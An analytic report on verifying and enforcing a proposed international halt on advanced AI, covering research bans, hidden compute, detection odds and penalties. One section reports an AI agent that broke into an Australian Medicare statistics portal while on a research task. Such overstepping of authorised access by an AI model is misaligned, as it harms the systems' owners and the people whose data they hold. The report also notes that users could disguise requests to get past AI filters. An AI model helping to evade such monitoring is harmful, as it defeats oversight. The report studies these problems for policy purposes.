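About two-thirds of the innovations with hardware figures (15 of 23) used the equivalent of 16 H100s or fewer, and two-thirds of the full sample (24 of 36) used less than 10²² FLOP. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and MIRI cites the study as a reason to restrict research too.

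The hardware result is weaker than it looks, because the two-thirds share excludes 10 of the 12 innovations that used the most operations, which have no hardware figure. If all 13 innovations without a figure had needed more than 16 H100s, the share would fall to 42%. The study also counts only published experiments, so it omits failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models. It covers no secret innovations from companies such as OpenAI and none from the later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully.

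The number of operations used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10²² FLOP, compared with five of the 28 earlier ones. Some of this growth may reflect companies having more chips. Even so, older discoveries, including the transformer, may be a poor guide to what a secret team would need now.

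The main reply to Barnett's study is that an idea is worth little until it works at scale. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. A secret team with eight H100s could have made about half of the discoveries Barnett studied, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But the team would not know which of its ideas would improve a frontier model. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips holds back research at the leading companies.

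### Restricted research and approved methods

The MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or evade the training limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials at the treaty body would divide the restricted topics into prohibited research and controlled research, and scientists could pursue controlled research under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

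Scher expects a ban to cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If efficiency now triples each year and progress slowed in proportion to a 90% cut in effort, a hundredfold gain would take 42 years instead of about four. The slowdown could be smaller, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. If progress varied with the square root of effort, for example, the same gain would take about 13 years.

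MIRI's researchers have no settled definition of restricted research. The draft lets officials revise the categories, and Scher's paper deliberately leaves open what a ban should cover. FlashAttention, one of the innovations in Barnett's sample, shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Academic researchers published it in 2022 as a more efficient way to do a standard calculation in language models, with mathematically identical results. It can make both medical and general-purpose models cheaper to train. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether to allow it, and a scientist who guessed wrong might go to prison.

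For training runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft avoids part of this problem with a list of approved methods. A developer would submit all the code and data for a planned run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on the list. An unlisted method would be grounds to stop the run and evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

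This relies on developers' need to test ideas at scale. A team could invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would have to show the method to inspectors to test it on a large monitored cluster. The list would not prevent tests on a large hidden cluster, and a developer might disguise a new method as an old one. An AI reviewer could search the code without revealing it to foreign inspectors. Scher warns that a developer might trick the reviewer, and that inspectors would need proof that it had reviewed all the code.

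### Watching the researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A treaty body could plausibly keep track of the companies' technical staff, but not of everyone who might have a useful idea.

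Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present, and monitor where they worked. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations. For example, a former frontier developer that now only served existing models might have auditors in its offices to check that it was not training better ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

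Governments could also make cheating less attractive to researchers who lost their jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work to make them less likely to sell their skills. This should be easier with AI researchers, who have better-paid alternatives than those scientists had.

Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects, and automated checks of code and AI use to work best in declared organisations. A cheaper measure is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their organisation is doing no restricted research. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent cheat. His rankings are informal judgments, and several measures need years of development.

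Such checks, including lie detectors, could easily harm innocent people. Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra layer of screening, although scientists have not established that they are reliable. Suppose ten of 5,000 researchers were working on a secret project, and a test caught 80% of them but also flagged 5% of the innocent. It would correctly flag eight people and wrongly flag about 250. An unreliable test would be a very poor basis for a penalty, though it might still help inspectors decide whom to interview again.

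### The costs to science and privacy

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but defend it as the only way to stop algorithms from making the limits on chips useless. Governments have restricted research before, though not always wisely. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even someone working privately. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996.

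A ban on AI research would affect a larger and more open field than nuclear weapons design. Scientists might avoid permitted work near the boundary of the ban, including safety research that could also make models more capable. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments, which suggests that researchers may accept limits more readily when they help write them. But the biologists were restricting particular experiments and could be much more specific than MIRI has been so far.

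The monitoring could be very intrusive. Scher's options include secure offices where researchers may not bring their own phones, and tracking software on work computers. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or surveillance beyond what the agreement requires. The danger would be greatest in countries where researchers could not challenge the monitoring in court.

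Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could itself give perhaps one to ten people unprecedented power. This argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon and think a halt would work, but much weaker for anyone who doubts either. Even for those who accept it, the case for monitoring depends on how many people are monitored. Auditing a few thousand employees of high-risk companies is comparable to what many people with security clearances already accept. Auditing everyone who attends an AI conference would be much harder to justify. Protected channels for whistleblowers intrude far less, so governments should probably start with them.

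### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers are useful only while people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project now needs both skilled people and chips, but it would need only chips if AI systems became good enough at research.

Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how quickly the number of people could cease to matter. It treats AI research as a collection of tasks, of which AI can do a share *a*. The tasks that still need humans hold back the rest, so even with unlimited compute there is a maximum:

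maximum research output = number of researchers ÷ (1 − *a*)^2.56

The exponent comes from Tadepalli's assumption about how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If AI could do half the tasks, ten researchers could do the work of at most 59 without AI. If it could do 90%, the maximum would be about 3,700. A hidden project with few chips would fall well short of these figures. Even so, a government could find ten loyal people much more easily than several thousand, and the smaller team would include fewer potential whistleblowers.

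Training limits could also erode faster if AI systems improve their own software. Tadepalli simulated this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could hold back a project with few chips, so the chance that a secret project would keep accelerating may well be lower.

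Inspectors could monitor the AI systems instead of the people, which would raise fewer objections about privacy. Automated filters on declared chips could look for models planning or coding restricted experiments. An agreement could also try to prevent anyone from training an AI that is skilled at research, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data and capping its score on tests of research skill. But nobody can yet reliably establish the limits of a model's abilities, and users could disguise their requests to get past the filters.

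None of these checks would cover a model running on hidden chips. If a developer published the weights of a model that was good at research before an agreement took effect, anyone could keep a copy and run it on relatively few chips. Enforcing the research ban would then depend mainly on finding secret data centres, which Scher already considers the hardest part of verification.

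## How large a secret state project could grow before it was found

No verification system will account for every chip, so a government deciding whether to join an agreement has to judge how much computing capacity a rival could hide and what the rival could build before anyone noticed. What the rival could build depends on how long the project stays hidden and how quickly a small, isolated team can make progress.

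### Estimates of hidden compute

Estimates run from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 3 million, partly because they measure different things. At the low end, supporters of a halt to superintelligence have guessed informally that between 10,000 and 500,000 would escape monitoring. That guess covers chips hidden before the agreement and gaming hardware adapted for AI. The chips could be scattered among many owners, so a single secret project might have far fewer.

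*How to Catch a GPU* uses sales figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Chip makers have produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and analysts can trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. According to the paper, they could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not firm, because a well-documented owner could hand chips to its government and report them as scrapped. The paper also concludes that nobody can rule out a single, actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

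The largest estimates come from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, publish their AI research and let each other check their data centres. According to the plan's analysis, as quoted by readers, a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American enforcement were competent.

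The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reported median is 1.5 million, before allowing for detection after the deal begins. In the branch with a secret Chinese project, that project has only about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world total. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, puts the untracked share at 1.5%, which would be 3 million. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, argues that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The owners might not declare all of it.

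Chip smuggling under American export controls suggests that these shares may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. The median is about 4% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, or three times the upper end of Plan A's range.

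An agreement that let inspectors into China should work better than export controls. Many of the smuggled chips presumably serve ordinary companies that could declare them, and old chips matter less as the world's stock grows. If all 660,000 were still working and hidden in 2029, they would be only 0.33% of the scenario's total. Even so, Plan A's range assumes much tighter control than the United States has achieved.

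All of these stocks are large compared with the limits in draft agreements. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long the hidden chips, running at half their top speed, would take to reach each limit.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Origin of the figure | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
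|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of the informal guess | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Upper figure for a concealed site in *How to Catch a GPU* | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 500,000 | Secret project in the Plan A scenario | 1 hour | 7 weeks |
| 3 million | Untracked share in *Introducing Plan A* | 11 minutes | 8 days |

Any of these stocks could exceed MIRI's limit within days. With a limit of 10²⁷, the size of the hidden stock matters much more, because a project with 10,000 chips would need several years to reach the limit, which would give others time to find the project.

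### From diverted chips to a working project

What a secret project could achieve depends on how many chips the government diverts, how many later fail, what signals the rest give off, how long others take to notice, and how fast the team makes progress until then. The AI Futures Project combined a model of hidden sites with a model of AI progress. The example below starts with the 500,000 H100-equivalents in its scenario and uses illustrative round numbers for most of the later steps.

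Diverting chips would be easiest before the agreement, when nobody was counting them. A government could buy smuggled chips, understate its domestic production or falsify sales records. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory once the agreement began, the hidden stock could hardly grow. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that inspectors would then only have to find chips made before the agreement.

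Some of the diverted chips would fail, though nobody seems to have a good estimate of how quickly. If 10% failed each year, about 295,000 of the 500,000 would still work after five years and 174,000 after ten. The project could try to buy replacements, but each purchase would increase the risk of being caught.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW of power, so 500,000 working H100s would draw about 650 MW. More efficient chips released three years later might need only about 160 MW. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might generate this much power covertly. The secret project in the Plan A scenario sits under a hydroelectric dam, which could presumably power it without using the public grid.

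The simplest way to model detection is to assume that other governments have the same chance of finding the project every year:

chance of staying hidden for t years = (1 − yearly chance of detection)^t

| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

The five weapons programmes compared earlier, from Iraq's enrichment plants to Fordow, stayed hidden for about seven years on average. That implies about a 14% chance of being found each year, which would give a project roughly a one in five chance of staying hidden for ten years. The true chance of detection may be lower, because the average leaves out any programme that nobody has found. It would also vary over a project's life. Construction and deliveries produce more signals than quiet operation, but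 the number of people who have worked on the project and might talk grows over time.

### Combining several weak signals

Inspectors who combine several methods don't need any one of them to be very good. Suppose satellites have a 30% chance of revealing a project, informants 40% and purchase records 20%. If the three are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, so the chance that at least one reveals it is about 66%.

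They are unlikely to be independent, because a government that hides its buildings well probably also chooses loyal staff and uses convincing front companies. Suppose that half of all projects are careful and half careless, with these chances of detection:

| Type of project | Satellites | Informants | Purchase records | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| Careless | 50% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
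| Average | 30% | 40% | 20% | 57% |

Each method still works as well on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds has fallen from 66% to 57%. For a careful project, the kind that other governments should worry about most, the chance is only 23%. In the worst case, satellites and purchase records would reveal only projects that informants had already exposed, and the combined chance of detection would be 40%, the same as with informants alone.

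Analysts can also share a mistaken assumption. If they all expect a secret data centre to be a large building with fans on the roof, they may all overlook one under a dam, much as experts looking for centrifuges overlooked the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium.

A new detection method helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones do. For example, whistleblowers and chip tracking could still expose a project spread across sites too small for satellites to detect, as Baker and colleagues and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) both argue.

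### Whether a small project could catch up

A secret project has to be detected before it succeeds, so a slow project is much less dangerous than a fast one. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects that publish their research. *Introducing Plan A* reports that even with 1.5% of the world's compute, a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

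In the scenario, AI systems would have fully automated AI research by 2030, only a year after the deal, if the countries had kept racing. The AI Futures Project says a secret project would need more than ten years to do that year of work because it has much less compute. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times as much as the secret project has. The project would need 200 years to do one year of the leaders' work if progress were proportional to compute, and about 14 years if progress varied with the square root of compute.

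The square root is only a rough guide. It gives about six years for a project with 3 million H100-equivalents, while *Introducing Plan A* gives a decade or more. The AI Futures Project must be assuming that a shortage of compute slows research more than the square root implies, or that a secret project faces other delays.

A secret project can also become dangerous without catching up with anyone. Under Plan A, the legal projects keep advancing until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of top human experts, and a secret project would spend those years behind them. Under a halt like MIRI's, the legal projects would stop advancing, and a project with 100,000 hidden chips might eventually pass them. Plan A's reassuring result therefore does not apply to a long halt, although a halt that also restricted research would give the secret team fewer new ideas to borrow.

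Leaked algorithms are the most obvious threat to Plan A's argument, because the plan requires companies to publish how they train their models, and a secret team could read what they publish. In the scenario, most progress comes from larger amounts of monitored compute, which is meant to limit the damage. Some methods depend on scale or on particular hardware, so they would be little use to a small project. But if published methods became ten times as efficient, 500,000 chips could do the work of 5 million with the old methods. By the square-root rule, the project would then need about 4.5 years instead of 14.

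A late start could be just as damaging. Scher and colleagues believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods would make it less effective. If AI systems were three months rather than a year from automating AI research when the agreement began, a secret project would have much less work left. The table combines these cases with a 20% yearly chance of detection.

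| Case | Time the project needs | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the leaders' work left | 14 years | 4% |
| Algorithms ten times as efficient | 4.5 years | 37% |
| Three months of the leaders' work left | 3.5 years | 45% |
| Both changes | 1.1 years | 78% |

These examples are illustrations, and the project in the first row would lose most of its chips to wear before it finished. But the examples show that the safety of Plan A depends heavily on when it begins. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal in 2029 would probably come too late to prevent it. Some of the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop, according to *Introducing Plan A*, so work on it would have to begin well before the deal.

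An agreement could also last too long. *Introducing Plan A* argues that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, an agreement between rivals who do not trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. This is one reason the plan aims to solve the main safety problems by about 2040.

### Whether a small chance of success would deter

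The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that the scenario's secret project stays hidden and advances quickly enough, and concludes that China would not find such a project worthwhile. Only the first row of the table above is consistent with that estimate.

Even if the figure is right, it is not enough to establish the conclusion. In the earlier deterrence example, the violator's expected loss was at most 40. On the same scale, an 8% chance of a prize worth 1,000 has an expected value of 80, so cheating would still be worthwhile. A government might well value superintelligence that highly, unless it expected to lose control of the system.

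A reader of the project's blog raised a different objection, that the deal would benefit China whether or not its secret project succeeded, because it would slow the United States. But China would get the same benefit by complying, and could lose it if a violation were discovered. The benefit is therefore a good reason to expect China to sign the deal, but it does little to suggest that China would cheat.

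### Deciding what an alarm means

Critics of Plan A have also objected that people have to interpret the evidence its instruments produce. For example, an official has to decide whether a gap in the chip register is a bookkeeping error or a sign of a secret project. Officials who negotiated the agreement may want to dismiss the gap as an error, while those who opposed it may want to treat it as proof of cheating.

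The difficulty remains even if everyone reasons carefully. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret project. The monitoring system has a 70% chance of raising an alarm if the project exists and a 5% chance if it does not. In 1,000 such cases, 100 countries would have a project and 70 of them would set off an alarm. Of the 900 innocent countries, 45 would also set one off. An alarm therefore means that the probability of a violation is

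70 ÷ (70 + 45) = 61%

If a government punished every country that set off an alarm, 39% of those punished would be innocent. The absence of an alarm would be fairly reassuring, since it would lower the probability of a project from 10% to about 3%, but 30 of the 100 real projects would go unnoticed.

How likely a secret project seems after an alarm also depends on what people believed beforehand. A friendly government that had put the chance at 2% should raise it to 22%, while a hostile one that started at 30% should raise it to 86%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence, but the friendly government would probably want to ask questions and the hostile one to act. A high starting estimate also helps to explain why analysts misread Iraq's aluminium tubes.

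More evidence can bring the two governments' estimates closer together. A second alarm with the same accuracy would raise the 61% to 96% if it were independent of the first. The friendly government's estimate would then reach 80% and the hostile one's 99%. But if both alarms came from the same informant or the same faulty register, the second would add nothing. Investigators therefore need to know where each piece of evidence came from, but intelligence agencies are often unwilling to reveal their sources.

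For these reasons, a single alarm is better grounds for an inspection than for a penalty. The parties could agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before inspectors may enter a site, which would reduce wishful or hostile interpretation. They would also need a deadline, because a secret project that needed only 1.1 years, as in the last row of the table, could finish if the parties spent a year arguing about the first alarm.

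### The dispute over a "shadow" project

Several years into a halt, the coalition's own researchers would know less and less about what a hidden team might have achieved. One proposed remedy is a supervised "shadow" project, in which international authorities would give a team about as many chips as they thought a secret project might have and watch how far the team got.

The case for a shadow project resembles the case for hiring people to break into one's own network. If the shadow team found a way to train a dangerous model on 50,000 chips, inspectors would know they had to find clusters of that size. If the team made little progress, governments could respond more calmly to ambiguous alarms. This information would become more valuable the longer a halt lasted.

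Opponents reply that the coalition would create the danger it set out to prevent, perhaps in pursuit of a rival that did not exist. If supervision were enough to make such research safe, governments could supervise AI development everywhere and would not need a halt. A shadow team with 100,000 H100s could also exceed the MIRI draft's limit within six hours, so the coalition would have to exempt itself from its central rule. Other countries would reasonably suspect that the exempt project was a cover for a real one. Any discovery that leaked could help an actual secret project, and spies would know where to look.

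The results might not be very informative either. The informal guess of 10,000 to 500,000 unmonitored chips spans a factor of 50, so the authorities would not know how many chips to give the shadow team. The team might also miss an idea that the hidden team had found, and its failure would then be falsely reassuring.

The dispute matters much less under Plan A, because its legal projects would be ahead of any secret one and would publish their methods, showing roughly what a smaller team could do. Under a strict halt, a more limited approach seems easier to defend: researchers could test the efficiency of new algorithms on models well below the training limit and use the results to estimate what a hidden cluster could achieve. These estimates would be less reliable, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, but nobody would have to build the dangerous model.

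## Enforcing the rules against companies, private groups and states outside the agreement

Private companies train most of the leading AI models, but a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. So before a government can punish a company for breaking an AI agreement, it needs a domestic law that makes the conduct illegal.

### From treaty to domestic law

Under the MIRI draft, each state would promise to obey the training limits and not to let anyone within its jurisdiction exceed them. Each state would also give a domestic agency the power to punish restricted research. If a company broke the rules, its government would have to act, and other governments could accuse that government of a violation if it did nothing.

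Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to American companies. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Most countries would therefore need to pass their laws before the agreement took effect. The Constitution would also require the US government to compensate the owners of any chips it seized.

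Domestic enforcement works only if officials are willing to act against powerful companies. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that another proposed treaty, *A Narrow Path* by the campaign group ControlAI, would probably struggle in China because it is based on a mistaken view of how one-party states work. An agency that answers to the same leaders as the company it inspects may well hesitate to embarrass the company or those leaders. This is one reason the MIRI draft has American and Chinese inspectors approve large training runs in person.

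### Licences, customer checks and punishments

A company that trained a model above 10²² FLOP without that approval would be breaking the rules, regardless of what the model could do. The draft would also presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, but the presumption would be harsh on a company that had miscounted its operations.

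Auditors could check licensed companies with the methods described earlier, and the law could require executives to certify their companies' compute records. American executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, and one who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for compute records would make it riskier for executives to deceive an auditor.

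Licences do little about customers who rent chips under a false name. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost about $1.1 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Cloud providers could verify who each large customer is, who owns it and what it plans to use the chips for, much as banks do for new accounts. But banks' record suggests that such checks may have limited effect. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

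The work may also cross borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft would make each government responsible for stopping the part on its territory.

Employees may know about violations that neither auditors nor cloud providers can see. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A government that mistreated a whistleblower would be violating the international agreement. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but note that other countries might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

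The punishment has to be large enough to matter to a rich company. Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million from a prohibited model and has a 50% chance of being caught and, if caught, a 50% chance of being fined. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the expected gain. Prison sentences for executives avoid part of this problem, because executives have to serve them personally, whereas a company can pay a fine out of its profits. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

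### What current rules can do

None of the main AI rules in force or about to take effect limits how large a model a company may train. They mostly require companies to manage and report risks, so enforcing them can show how well governments police AI companies, but not how well they could enforce a size limit.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
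| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documentation; risk controls for the most advanced models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | None |

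Illinois also has a law on AI audits, which gives auditing a legal basis that it lacks under the White House accord. By early December, no penalty against a leading AI developer had been reported under any of these four instruments, and none was yet possible under New York's law.

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

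Restricting a company's access to the EU market could hurt it more than a fine. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If it made a quarter of its sales in the EU, it would lose that much in sales after about six weeks off the market. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system could be more disruptive than a fine.

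So far, the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Others, about safety and security, went to developers the Commission has not named.

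In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use its full powers, including fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use itself.

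Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, since investigations of large companies often take years. But the Commission also faces foreign pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Such threats lower *c*, the chance that a penalty follows a proven violation.

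American states that regulate AI may meet resistance from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*.

The federal alternative is much weaker. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

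The signatories of Trump's AI safety pact "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

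The accord has since become somewhat more definite. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public will be able to see whether they meet these dates. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each of the six companies could pass a different audit.

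### The Medicare breach as a test of self-reporting

Most of these rules rely on companies to report their own failures. A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how slow this can be. An AI agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament.

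| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |

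OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay, but his government also took nine days to pass the news from the agency to his office.

Self-reporting did reveal the breach, which government systems had failed to detect, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia might never have learned of it without OpenAI. But the company had a strong reason to look after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it found the breach only in the review that followed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

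A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Australia could have known by 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner. To shorten the first 54 days, regulators would have to require companies to review their agents' activity regularly. A report to an American regulator might also not reach the Australian government, and a breach this small might not count as critical.

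The Medicare breach was also easy to disclose. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australian ministers called the impact minor. A company that had secretly trained a prohibited model would have much more to lose by reporting itself.

Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by reducing or cancelling the fine for a company that confesses to price-fixing. For this to work, the reduced fine has to be smaller than the full fine multiplied by the chance that a silent company is caught and punished. If that chance were 10%, a company would gain by confessing only if confession cut the fine by more than 90%. A reduction that large might look like letting the company go unpunished, so regulators would do better to combine a smaller reduction with a higher chance of detection.

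### Criminal groups

Criminals would not apply for a licence or report themselves. In a discussion of MIRI's post on covert projects, a reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have money and an interest in new weapons, and governments have failed to defeat them. The reader expected a ban to leave many chips without a legal use and many researchers willing to defect. Superintelligence would also be more tempting to build if everyone else had stopped working on it.

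A member of the MIRI team called this a "non-trivial problem" but disputed some of the premises. The draft lets owners keep using their chips to run existing models under monitoring, so the chips would remain valuable on the legal market. The team member also said that governments would crack down on smuggling and that few people have the skills to build a frontier model. Some of those people might join a cartel, but social pressure and police work would discourage most of them, just as they discourage most potential recruits to terrorism.

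This reply is more convincing about superintelligence than about the training limit. A cartel could buy 1,000 smuggled H100s for about $30 million at normal prices, and running at half speed, they would reach the draft's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them 63 years, so a cartel could violate the agreement fairly easily and still be far from a dangerous model. But if algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, after four years the same chips could match that larger run in about nine months. The reply therefore also depends on the research ban working.

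Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the closest precedent for a rich private group with its own scientists. It recruited chemists, bought ingredients through its own companies and built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. But the plant never worked properly, the sarin was impure, and the cult's attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

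Money and willing experts were not enough to make Aum good at building weapons, which supports MIRI's point about skills. But the cult still killed people with poor-quality sarin. Police had linked sarin residue to its compound months before, and were still planning a raid for 22 March when the cult attacked on 20 March. Aum's status as a religious organisation had made the police cautious, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until that April.

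### States that cannot act and states that will not

Japan failed to stop Aum, but it did not protect the cult, and it eventually arrested the leaders and dismantled the programme. Other governments would therefore have had little reason to punish Japan. They would have more reason to punish a government that knowingly shielded a private AI project.

International law already makes a similar distinction. A state is responsible for a private group's conduct if it directs or controls the group, or later adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise, it is generally responsible only for its own failure to take reasonable steps. The MIRI draft goes further by requiring each state to prohibit *and prevent* dangerous AI development on its territory. Read strictly, this would put a government in violation even if it had tried hard and failed.

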